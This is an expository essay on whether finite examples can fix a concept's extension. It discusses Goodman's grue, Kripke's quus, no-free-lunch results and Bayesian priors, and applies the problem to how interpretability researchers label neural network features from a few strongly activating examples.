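# Grue, quus and whether finite examples can fix what a concept covers

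## What would it mean for examples to fix a concept?

Any finite set of examples fits many concepts, which differ on cases that nobody has examined yet. This problem, the underdetermination of concepts by examples, arises in both philosophy and machine learning. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave it its best-known form in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a time t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. In 1982 Saul Kripke, writing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, added "quus", a function equal to addition when both numbers are below 57 and equal to 5 otherwise, and used it to ask what makes it true that a person means one thing and not another. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the problem when they look at some of the inputs to which a part of the network responds strongly and name that part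 after what those inputs share.

### A word and its examples

A child learning English watches a Dalmatian named Max run by and hears an adult say "dog". At this point the word could mean almost anything that includes Max. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) lists some of the options: all dogs, all mammals, all Dalmatians, Max alone, all spotted things, all dogs except Labradors, all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. It also lists a grue-like option, which covers dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later.

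Each entry is a different concept, a way of sorting cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. The extension of a concept is the full set of cases it applies to, whether or not anyone has examined them, so the extension of *dog* includes dogs that died in the Bronze Age and dogs not yet born. An example is one case with a verdict on whether the concept applies to it, such as "Max is a dog". The label is the word or description people use for the concept, in this case "dog".

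A concept is not quite the same as its extension. Equilateral triangles and equiangular triangles are the same triangles, but sorting by side length is different from sorting by angle. Some researchers drop the distinction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as only a set of inputs, because people who interpret networks already use sets of examples to infer and check their interpretations. The distinction matters little for Max, since the rival meanings of "dog" already have different extensions.

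Examples would fix a concept, in the plainest sense, if they ruled out every extension but one. Max does not do this. Yet children of two or three learn roughly what "dog" covers from a few examples, mostly without hearing what is *not* a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum recount a 1978 experiment by Carey and Bartlett in which an adult pointed to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children took "chromium" to mean olive green after one or two such requests, and about half still remembered the pairing about five weeks later. So something narrows the possible extensions. Xu and Tenenbaum propose that the child starts with a prior, a weight on each hypothesis before seeing any examples, and that the examples then shift the weights.

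### How a feature gets its label

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs are close to the ones its makers want. A feature is a unit, a direction (a fixed combination of many units) or some other pattern inside the network that researchers treat as standing for something. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input.

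Researchers use "feature" both for a part inside the network and for the thing in the world that it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this double use often makes researchers misunderstand each other. It is safer to use "feature" only for the part inside the network and "content" for what that part represents.

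To label a feature, a person or, now usually, another language model runs a lot of text or images through the network, collects the inputs on which the feature is most active, and describes what they have in common. In the standard pipeline, as described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model reads strongly activating texts and writes a description (the survey's example is Python code that reads and writes files). A second model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The description scores higher the closer these predictions are to the real activations. The method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which came with GPT-4 explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2.

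A label can be based on only a few examples. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the describing model gets ten tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the feature is most active and fifteen on which its activation is zero, each with five tokens of context on either side. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses at most five samples, and the model must complete "this neuron activates for ..." in one sentence, without hedging. A label such as "Python code that reads and writes files" covers every such program that anyone will ever write, though the evidence for it is a page of snippets. OpenAI's team warned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail badly on unfamiliar text, since it only describes a correlation.

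### Counting the candidates

Suppose there are N possible inputs, and a concept either includes or excludes each of them. (A feature's activations come in degrees, so this requires a threshold; Zhang and colleagues count an input as included when the activation is above zero.) With two options for each input, there are 2^N possible extensions. Each new input examined rules out exactly half of the remaining extensions, those that give the other verdict. After m inputs, 2^(N−m) extensions still fit all the verdicts.

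Examples fix a concept's extension by themselves only when no cases are left unexamined. With 20 inputs, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible extensions. One verdict cuts them to 524,288, and twelve cut them to 2^8, or 256. Those twelve verdicts settle the examined inputs but none of the other eight. For each unexamined input, 128 of the remaining extensions include it and 128 exclude it, because every extension that includes it is matched by one that differs only there. This holds whichever twelve inputs were examined, even if all twelve verdicts were "yes". After nineteen verdicts, two extensions still remain, and they disagree about the twentieth input.

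Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the same thing for functions with any finite number k of possible outputs. They show that k^(N−m) functions fit the data, and that at any unseen point, an equal share of them gives each possible output. In their example, an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Nearly everyone will guess that it returns 0 for 0, assuming that its output always equals its input. But the remainder of x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) after division by 19 also fits all three points, and it equals 9 when x is 0. In all, 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them return 0 for 0.

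Examples leave far more possible concepts open for a language model feature than in the toy case. The snippets in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* are eleven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 5 × 10^51 possible snippets of that length, and the describing model is given twenty-five. If a concept either covers a snippet or doesn't, the number of concepts that fit the examples is 2 raised to the number of unseen snippets. Testing the label on a few hundred more snippets lowers that exponent by only a few hundred.

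Most of the 256 extensions are scattered collections that no one would think of as a concept, and the same goes for most of the 288 quintillion functions. It is fair to object to counting them, but excluding them requires a standard for what counts as a concept. The twelve verdicts do not provide that standard, since the scattered candidates fit them perfectly.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A result in machine learning theory implies that all rules for guessing the unexamined cases do equally well when averaged over every extension that fits the examples. In the case of twenty inputs, twelve of them examined, a learner's guesses about the other eight are all correct under one of the 256 surviving extensions, all wrong under one, and half correct under 70. The average over all 256 is four correct out of eight, whatever rule the learner uses. A rule that made the opposite guess every time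 would have the same tally. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a smaller example with eight kinds of oatmeal, each tasty or not, of which the learner has tried six. Four classifications remain, and every rule gets both untried kinds right under one of them, both wrong under another, and one of the two right under the other two.

David Wolpert published the general theorem in the 1990s. It shows that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set, averaged over all possible correct classifications of the inputs. For yes-or-no classifications, that is the error rate of a coin toss. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert illustrates the result with cross-validation, which means choosing among algorithms by testing each on data held back from its training. Averaged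 over all possible classifications, someone who always chose the algorithm that did worst on the held-back data would do as well as someone who chose the best.

The theorem's result depends on averaging over all extensions with equal weight, which is a strong assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner whose prior is equal over all extensions never learns anything. After nineteen verdicts out of twenty, it still gives the last input a probability of one half of falling under the concept. Critics of Wolpert, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite with approval, replied that equal weighting describes a random universe in which learning is impossible, so naturally all algorithms do equally badly there. Wolpert denies recommending equal weighting and treats it as a mathematical tool, but in the 1990s he also held that anyone who relies on a particular algorithm must prove that the world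 suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify the equal weighting and has not done so.

They seem right, because equal weighting amounts to a firm opinion that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, even though it sounds neutral. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse a weaker claim that doesn't depend on equal weighting. For any rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. A learner that succeeds must therefore favour some extensions over others before seeing the data.

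Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot show which extensions to favour. They repeat the count with whole problems in place of single inputs and find that knowing the complete solution to every past problem leaves every solution to the next one open, again in equal shares. They also illustrate the point with an endless population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from questions to answers, in which a wrong answer is fatal. If the first generation contains all functions in equal proportion, the creatures that survive three days of questions do no better than chance on the fourth. For selection to produce good guessers, some functions must already be more common than others in the starting population.

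### Two questions

The count and the theorem both assume that one extension is right and that the learner's job is to find it. The learner must then answer the evidential question of which extension the evidence supports. The child faces this question about Max, because "dog" already has a meaning in English, which the adults know and the child is trying to learn.

Adult English speakers have applied the word "dog" a finite number of times, and countless extensions agree with all of those uses. One of them leaves out every Labrador born after next Tuesday. Calling such a puppy a dog would surely be correct. The constitutive question is what about the speakers and their past makes the extension that includes the puppy the right one. More sightings of Max don't help answer it, because the difficulty does not come from anything the child has failed to see.

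Kripke separated the question of what makes it true that a speaker meant something from the question of how anyone knows it by imagining a sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the speaker perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that could bear on what they meant by "plus", then asks which of these facts makes it the case that they meant addition. If the speaker still cannot point to one, the problem is not ignorance. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg disagrees and reads the challenge as one about knowledge. The difficulty also extends beyond arithmetic. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, observes that meaning something by a word implies endlessly many truths about how one ought to apply it, and this is as true of "dog" as of "plus".

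Answering the evidential question does not necessarily answer the constitutive one. The simplicity of a hypothesis about what someone means may be an excellent reason to favor it, but it does not follow that simplicity makes the hypothesis true.

Both questions come up for features. "What else activates this feature?" is evidential, and researchers can make progress on it by running more inputs through the network. Williams and colleagues raise the constitutive question when they ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Suppose a feature is active on every cat and also on porcelain cats. It may stand for cats, in which case its activation on porcelain cats is an error, or it may stand for cat-shaped things, in which case there is no error. A complete record of its activations on every possible input would be the same in either case.

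## What is grue, and why does the evidence not favour green?

Goodman compared two inferences in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the 1955 book that made grue famous. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper conducts electricity, but a man in a room who is his parents' third son is not evidence that every man in the room is a third son. Both inferences go from "this A is B" to "all As are B", so the form of the sentences cannot explain why one is good and the other is bad.

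The difference seems to involve laws of nature. If the spoon in the drawer were made of copper, it would conduct electricity. But even if every man in the room happens to be a third son, another man who walked in wouldn't have to be one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, lawlike statements support claims about what would happen, and their instances confirm them. Neither is true of accidental generalizations. This distinction only helps someone who can already tell which statements are lawlike, and Goodman invented grue to show how hard that is.

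### Two predictions from one notebook

Let the time t in the definition of grue be the first moment of the year 2100. A thing is then grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the colours: something is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller looked at yesterday is grue, and so is a blue stone that stays buried until 2150. (In some later versions of the puzzle, grue things do turn from green to blue at t, but this makes little difference to the argument.)

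A gemologist might keep a notebook recording the colour of every emerald examined so far, all of them green. Every entry dates from before t, so the gemologist could replace "green" with "grue" throughout and each entry would still be true. If the original entries support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, the rewritten ones seem to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue just as strongly.

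The two hypotheses disagree about the next emerald first examined after t. If all emeralds are green, it will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because a grue thing not examined before t is blue. So the same notebook supports two predictions that cannot both come true. If we defined similar words with red or yellow in place of blue, the notebook would support predictions of those colours as well.

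Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases. "Green" appears to be projectible and "grue" does not, and the "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining the difference. The old riddle came from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that past experience cannot guarantee anything about the future, so bread that has always nourished us might one day fail to. Goodman thought it was a mistake to ask for such a guarantee and wanted only an accurate rule for telling good inductions from bad ones.

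### Why the priors decide

Probability theory makes it clear why the notebook is no help. Let G be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, R the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, and E the evidence that every emerald examined so far, before t, has been green. Bayes' theorem says how the evidence changes the odds between the two hypotheses:

P(G | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | R)] × [P(G) / P(R)]

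If all emeralds are green, then every emerald examined before t is certain to be green, so P(E | G) = 1. If all emeralds are grue, every emerald examined before t is also certain to be green, so P(E | R) = 1. The fraction in the first pair of brackets is therefore 1, which leaves

P(G | E) / P(R | E) = P(G) / P(R)

Seeing the emeralds does not change the odds between G and R. Suppose someone begins with a probability of 10% for G and 0.1% for R. The remaining 89.9% goes to hypotheses on which emeralds vary in colour, and these together give the notebook's run of green only a 1% chance. After the observations in the notebook, G has a probability of about 90.9% and R about 0.91%. Both have risen about ninefold, so G is still a hundred times as probable as R. More green emeralds before t would bring G close to 99% and R close to 1% without changing the ratio. Someone who started with equal priors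 for G and R would end up near 50% for each, however many emeralds they saw before t.

So a Bayesian can explain why people expect green emeralds by saying that people give the grue hypothesis a very low prior probability. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, describes this reply and notes that the evidence still raises the probability of both hypotheses. That conflicts with Goodman, who held that green emeralds confirm only the green hypothesis. The philosopher Elliott Sober warns against assuming Goodman's claim when stating the problem, since the relevant difference between the hypotheses may be something other than whether their instances confirm them.

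The first emerald examined after t will separate G from R, because R gives it no chance of being green. But there is a version of grue for every later date, and if that emerald is green, all of those versions will still fit the evidence. Giving grue a low prior also needs a good reason.

### Does only "grue" mention a time?

An obvious reason to distrust "grue" is that its definition, unlike that of "green", contains a date. In 1947 Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, proposed that induction should use only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions do not refer to any particular time, place or object. This rules out "grue", but also generalizations about the men in one particular room.

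Goodman answered that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words a language starts with. The table below gives the grue-language word for an object of each colour, depending on whether it was examined before the time in the definition of grue.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need definitions of "green" and "blue", which they could get from the same table. Something is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Something is blue if it is bleen and someone examines it before t, or if it is grue and nobody does. For these speakers, the suspicious date is in the definition of "green". Their definitions are the English speaker's with "green" and "grue" swapped, and "blue" and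 "bleen" swapped. Carnap's test therefore favours green in English and grue in the other language.

Norton thinks that this symmetry is the only new thing about the new riddle. It was already known that a pattern can continue in more than one way. In 1874, the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had collected number patterns, some of which broke down after a long run. The symmetry adds an argument that no theory of induction could ever prefer green, because "grue" has every formal advantage in the other language that "green" has in English. An English speaker might object that green emeralds from before and after t are the same colour, while grue ones are not. But the grue speaker can have a word that works like "same" and applies to pairs of grue emeralds.

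### Entrenchment

Goodman accepted that the definitions are symmetrical and looked for the difference in how people had used the two predicates. People have made many predictions with "green" and practically none with "grue". Goodman called this record a predicate's entrenchment. Past predictions with any predicate that applies to the same things also count, so the French word *vert* adds to the entrenchment of "green". A new predicate can inherit some entrenchment from an older one it derives from.

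Goodman then used entrenchment to define which hypotheses are projectible. A hypothesis is supported if some examined cases agree with it, violated if some examined case contradicts it, and exhausted if no cases remain to be examined. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with better-entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.

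"All emeralds are green" meets every condition. "All emeralds are grue" is also supported, unviolated and unexhausted, but the green hypothesis overrides it, so it is unprojectible. Goodman also allowed for ties, in which two conflicting hypotheses both have good records and neither is overridden. Both are then nonprojectible, and the evidence does not justify choosing between them.

The usual objection is that all this describes our habits without justifying them. If a community had predicted with "grue" for centuries, then under Goodman's rule its members should keep doing so and expect blue emeralds after t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Goodman's answer by comparing induction with deduction. People accept rules of logic because the rules fit the inferences they already find valid, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. They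 adjust rules and inferences until the two agree, a procedure John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. If deduction has no deeper justification than this, it seems unfair to demand one for induction.

That is a reasonable response to Hume, but the only reason it gives for thinking that the next emerald is more likely to be green is that people have always talked that way. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) also offers counterexamples, some to the whole theory and others to parts of it.

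Counting past predictions raises a further difficulty, because every green thing examined before t was also grue. To credit those predictions to green, Goodman has to assume that the word "green" already had the extension of green and not of grue. He cannot use entrenchment to support that assumption, because entrenchment depends on it.

Entrenchment may well partly explain how a language model labels a feature. The model writes its description in ordinary English, so concepts that people have long used have an advantage over grue-like rivals before the model processes any snippets. But English speakers' past use of a concept is not evidence about the feature.

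### If nobody had examined the emeralds

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that the problem lies in how people obtain their examples of grue things. Each green emerald in the notebook is grue only because someone examined it before t. If nobody had, it would still have been green, but it would have been bleen instead of grue. On Jackson's view, anyone who knows this is not entitled to infer that the other emeralds are grue because the examined ones are.

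This reply is attractive because it treats grue as a case of something familiar. Suppose someone has seen only cooked lobsters, all of them red. If they know that those lobsters would not be red if they had not been cooked, they are not justified in concluding that lobsters in the sea are red.

Jackson's original condition failed to block a bad inference about another of Goodman's inventions, the "emerose", which is either an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. All the emeroses in the notebook are green, and they would have been green even if nobody had examined them. But it would be absurd to conclude that all emeroses are green, since then unexamined roses would be green. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the requirement that the examined things would still have belonged to the same population if nobody had examined them. This blocks the inference, because the emeralds in the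 notebook would not have been emeroses if they had gone unexamined.

A believer in grue can reject Jackson's starting point by saying that if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been grue, and therefore blue. Adina Roskies objected in 2008 that Jackson cannot claim to know otherwise without begging the question. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that the two sides are no longer in symmetrical positions. Everyone agrees that "green" can be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen", but whether an emerald would have had a different colour if nobody had looked at it is a question about how the world works, and according to our physics and chemistry, it would not. Warren argues that it is legitimate to rely on established science when judging a single inference with a newly invented word.

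Christopher Dorst gives another version of the objection. On the standard account, "if nobody had examined it, it would have been green" is true of an emerald when the emerald is green in the possible worlds most similar to ours where nobody examined it. A grue speaker thinks that grue things are alike, and so may count a world where the unexamined emerald is blue as more similar to ours than one where it is green. Warren answers that someone who used "similar" and "would have been" this way would no longer mean what we mean by them, and so wouldn't be disagreeing with us.

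Warren's reply to Roskies seems right but incomplete. A gemologist does not have to defend the whole of optics before drawing a conclusion about emeralds. But optics also rests on finitely many observations, all made before t, and someone could write a rival optics that fits every one of them and has unexamined emeralds turn out blue. Warren says that we prefer the ordinary theory because it explains better, and that choosing explanations differs from choosing predicates to project. This moves the problem to the choice of explanation, because the observations do not determine what makes one explanation better than another.

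### Norton's dilemma

If a believer in grue rewrote all of science in the grue language, including the colour charts and the word "same", any fact that seemed to favour green would have an exact counterpart that favoured grue. Norton welcomes this symmetry, arguing that if no fact in science distinguishes the two descriptions, they are very probably the same theory in two notations, just as one inch and 2.54 centimetres are the same length. "All emeralds are green" in one notation and "all emeralds are grue" in the other would then describe the same stones, and evidence ought to support them equally. Anyone who still thinks that they describe different worlds has to believe in a difference that science cannot express.

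Norton gives an example from physics in which all lengths and durations double and all masses halve at time t. The measured speed of light would not change, and neither would Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Norton leaves out gravity because the gravitational constant would come out four times as large, making the change detectable. Before t, an emerald reflects green light with a frequency of 550 terahertz. Afterwards it reflects infrared light of 275 terahertz, measured in the old units. But every clock also runs at half its former speed, so anyone who measures the light will still get 550 terahertz and see green. Norton sees no reason to think that the grue-like description "green before t and infrared afterwards" refers to anything except ordinary green emeralds in different units.

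Making the symmetry perfect without rewriting all of science takes a lot of contrivance. Norton tries it with a world where each emerald is shaped like a right hand, a left hand or a sphere. A thing is "reft-handed" if someone examines it before t and it is right-handed, or if nobody does and it is left-handed. If the emeralds share a space, people can carry a glove from one to another and find out which are right-handed. So Norton puts each emerald in its own space, where there is no fact about whether two emeralds have the same handedness. In that world, "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" have the same factual content, namely that no emerald is a sphere.

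The symmetry between green and grue fails in our world, and a theory of induction can use whatever breaks it. Norton uses the fact that gems of one type generally have the same physical properties, including colour. Grue-like properties are not constant in this way. Norton holds that particular facts like this justify inductions, and that no universal rule does.

This is a good answer to the claim that symmetry dooms every theory of induction, but it is less help with choosing between green and grue. A difference between the two does not yet show which to project, so the choice depends on the fact about gems. People know that fact from the gems they have examined, and the rival claim that unexamined emeralds are the exception fits those gems equally well. Norton grants that the fact needs support from further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and counts this as part of Hume's old problem.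 That may be right, but it does not make it easier to say what the examples support.

### Can anyone measure grue?

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, looks to measurement for the missing asymmetry. Scorzato starts from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's idea that natural properties form convex regions in a space of qualities such as colour. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Scorzato requires convexity only of the margin of error of a direct measurement. A thermometer can show 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single direct reading of a room's temperature is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

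Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found green emerald at almost exactly time t. The colorimeter and the clock each have a small error, so the result is a small box on a chart of colour against time. In the grue language, the box splits in two, because the emerald counts as grue in the part before t and bleen in the part after. Scorzato concludes that people can measure grue only indirectly, by measuring colour and time and inferring grue from them.

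Scorzato argues that a grue speaker couldn't simply build a grue detector, because we are free to choose our basic words but not what we can measure directly. Widening the region to make it a single unbroken one would include possibilities that the colorimeter and clock had ruled out, which makes the detector less accurate. Shrinking it to a single unbroken region would require more precision than the instruments have. A detector that matched the instruments without either change would need new laws of physics and at least one new quantity to measure. The grue theory needs more assumptions than the green theory because it would have to add these while keeping the old quantities, since some other objects stay green across t even according to the grue hypothesis.

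Grue is also harder to apply in practice than green. Someone who finds a drawer of green emeralds long after t, with no record of when each was first examined, can see their colour but can't tell which are grue and which are bleen.

Scorzato does not think that convexity alone solves the riddle. Requiring it would exclude good theories, since they use concepts that nobody can measure at all, such as the wave function of a quark. It would also admit theories made of one crude rule and a long list of exceptions, since these can use only convex properties. Scorzato therefore also measures a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest statement of its assumptions, and prefers the simpler of two equally accurate theories. Without some restriction on how a theory may be stated, this measure would be worthless, because one can always let a symbol Ξ stand for everything the theory claims and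 write the theory as "Ξ = 0". Scorzato counts only formulations that allow the same measurements with the same precision, which "Ξ = 0" generally does not.

Unlike entrenchment, this rule does not depend on how long people have used a word. But Scorzato does adopt the working assumption that conciseness is a virtue in a theory, and tests it by asking whether the rule matches choices on which scientists broadly agree. Scorzato does not try to justify the rule by its future success, because he regards that as a return to Hume's problem. The objection that Goodman described our habits without justifying them therefore applies here too. The rule also depends on which quantities are directly measurable, and Scorzato accepts that scientists can test this only together with the rest of a theory. Even if we grant all of this, the observations in the gemologist's notebook still have a probability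 of 1 under both hypotheses, so the preference for shorter assumptions can only make a difference through the priors.

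## What does quus add to grue?

The gemologist in Goodman's puzzle knows what "green" and "grue" mean and only has to predict the colour of the next emerald. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies the same kind of construction to the meanings themselves. Kripke defines the function quus, written ⊕, like this:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

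So 20 ⊕ 30 is 50, the same as 20 + 30, but 68 ⊕ 57 is 5. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, Jones answers 125. A sceptic suggests that Jones has always meant quus by "plus", and should therefore answer 5 to keep using the word as before. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but disputes that Jones's word "plus" stood for the sum. The example doesn't depend on the choice of 57, because everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so there is always a larger one at which the two functions could differ.

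The sceptic asks what Jones meant in the past because they need some words whose meaning they can take for granted while they argue. But if no fact made it true that Jones meant addition yesterday, no fact makes it true that Jones means addition today. Kripke says that anyone who sincerely suggested that Jones meant quus would be crazy. The suggestion is not contradictory, though, so if it is false, some fact about Jones ought to show that. The sceptic has granted Jones perfect memory and access to all the relevant facts. If Jones still cannot find a fact that rules out quus, it seems to follow that nobody ever means anything by any word.

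Kripke finds that conclusion intolerable and does not endorse the argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* notes, Kripke offered the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and suspected Wittgenstein would have disapproved of many of its formulations. Philosophers often credit it to an imaginary author called Kripkenstein.

### Two conditions on an answer

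A fact that refutes the sceptic must pick out addition and no other function. For example, it has to make 4 the correct answer to "2 + 2" and 125 the correct answer to "68 + 57". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition. Hardly any philosophers reject it, because a word that nobody could use correctly or incorrectly would be meaningless.

Kripke also requires the fact to show why Jones is justified in answering 125, so that the answer is not a leap in the dark. Philosophers disagree about what this normativity condition demands. On a strong reading, anyone who means addition by "plus" has an obligation to answer 125, whatever they want. Daniel Whiting defends a version in which other considerations can outweigh this obligation. Critics such as Anandi Hattiangadi reply that meaning only settles which answers are correct. On their view, Jones ought to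 give the correct answer if Jones wants to tell the truth or be understood, but a pupil who says "5" as a joke has not neglected a duty. Kripke seems to side with the critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke told a seminar in 2021 that the condition was only meant in this conditional sense from the start.

Other readers take the condition to be about guidance, so that Jones must be able to support the answer by citing whatever makes it true that Jones means addition. Crispin Wright wants an explanation of how people know what they mean without working it out from evidence.

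The sceptic can raise the problem from the extensionality condition alone, without winning this dispute. If nothing determines that Jones means addition rather than quus, there is no correct answer for Jones to be justified in giving.

### Past use, instructions and experiences

All of Jones's past sums involved numbers below 57, where addition and quus agree, so they don't show which one he meant. Even if Jones resolved at school to "go on in the same way", that doesn't settle it, because someone who meant quus and now answers 5 is also going on in the same way.

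A general rule can settle what Jones means by "plus" only if something has already settled what the rule itself means. Kripke considers a rule that Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls the "Marble Rule". To add x and y, count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, push the heaps together and count the result. If Jones learned this rule, and "count" meant counting, then "plus" must have meant addition. But Jones has only ever counted finitely many heaps, and the sceptic suggests that by "count" Jones meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps of which at least one had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. Anyone who follows the Marble Rule by quounting computes quus. Jones could explain "count" in other words, but the sceptic can reinterpret those as well.

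Mental images have the same problem. Suppose Jones once pictured a green patch and decided to use "green" for everything of that colour. The patch was also grue. Kowalenko's *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox* quotes Kripke's suggestion that by "same colour" Jones may have meant "same schmolor", which would match green things from before t with blue things from after it. A distinctive feeling of adding wouldn't help either, because even if Jones had it with every sum, it would not contain an answer to 68 + 57. Kripke also rejects appeals to the workings of an adding machine and to the simplicity of the addition hypothesis.

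Perhaps meaning addition is a basic state of mind that does not consist of anything else. Kripke calls this desperate because it leaves the state, and Jones's confidence about being in it, completely mysterious. Kripke also doubts that any state of a finite mind could rule out every quus-like interpretation. Warren Goldfarb objects that Kripke is in effect looking only for physical facts. Paul Boghossian argues that Kripke needs to show that something is wrong with irreducible facts about meaning, and never does. Boghossian is sympathetic to such facts about the contents of thoughts, though not about the meanings of words. Calling the state basic doesn't explain how it covers sums that Jones has never considered. But that refutes the view only if facts about meaning must have an explanation in other terms, which its defenders deny.

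### What Jones would have said

Many philosophers have looked for an answer in dispositions, meaning what a person would do in given circumstances, whether or not these ever occur. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, illustrates the appeal with people who use the invented word "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when ripe. When they come across a shade that none of them has seen before, their past use of the word does not settle whether it is karatakai. But there may be a fact about what they would have said if they had met the shade earlier, and it is natural to use that fact to decide. Similarly, Jones had never worked out 68 + 57 but would have answered 125 if asked. On the simplest dispositional theory, to mean addition by "plus" just is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

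This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. The sceptic responds with the finitude problem. Jones has no disposition to give the sum of two numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers that Jones could handle and to equal 5 for all other pairs. Jones's dispositions fit addition and the new quus equally well.

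The error problem arises with much smaller numbers. Suppose Smith never carries when adding. Asked for 19 + 19, Smith adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8, forgets the 1 and gets 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. But if Smith's dispositions determine what "plus" means, then Smith means some other function, and 28 is its correct value. Similarly, people are disposed to call white things red in certain lighting, and on the simple theory that would make "red" true of those white things.

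Kripke adds that a disposition concerns what Jones *will* answer, whereas meaning concerns what Jones *should* answer. How much this normativity condition adds depends on what "should" means. If it means only that 125 is the correct answer, a theory that solved the error problem would already meet most of this condition.

### From glass to long addition

Simon Blackburn replied to the finitude problem in 1984 by comparing a person's dispositions to the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it in any of infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. So an object can have a disposition that it will never be able to show. Blackburn suggests that Jones's dispositions also extend beyond the sums Jones can complete, and that for very large numbers, the answer that fits Jones's meaning is the one Jones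 would reach by repeating the usual procedures enough times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Blackburn is not entitled to the word "procedures", because using a procedure means following a rule, and the question is whether Jones is following the rule for addition or the one for quus. Boghossian objected in 2015 on different grounds. On Alpha Centauri the glass would be the same glass with the same internal structure, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add sufficiently large numbers. With a brain like that, Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody concludes that Jones has the potential to be world champion. Boghossian seems right, because the more of Jones we have to replace to get the sum, the less the answer has to do with Jones.

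In 2020 Jared Warren proposed an account that doesn't rely on imagining people with bigger brains. He says that a person has a "composite" disposition to give an answer when they have a linked disposition for each of the steps that produce it. As Guardo explains it, Jones may have no disposition to answer "1,091 + 2,906" straight off, but will reach 3,997 by working through the columns. Each column requires adding two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only 200 different steps to learn. Someone so slow that they would die before finishing 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825 can still have the composite disposition to give the sum, because they can do the individual steps, such as adding 1 and 3 in the fourteenth column from the right.

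This improves on Blackburn's reply, because Jones could take any one of these steps today. But Jones is also disposed to die before finishing a long enough sum. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird made a similar point in 2008 against an earlier dispositional theory. People are disposed to wither and decay within a certain number of years, and it is not obvious why a theory of meaning should ignore that disposition but count their disposition to give the sum.

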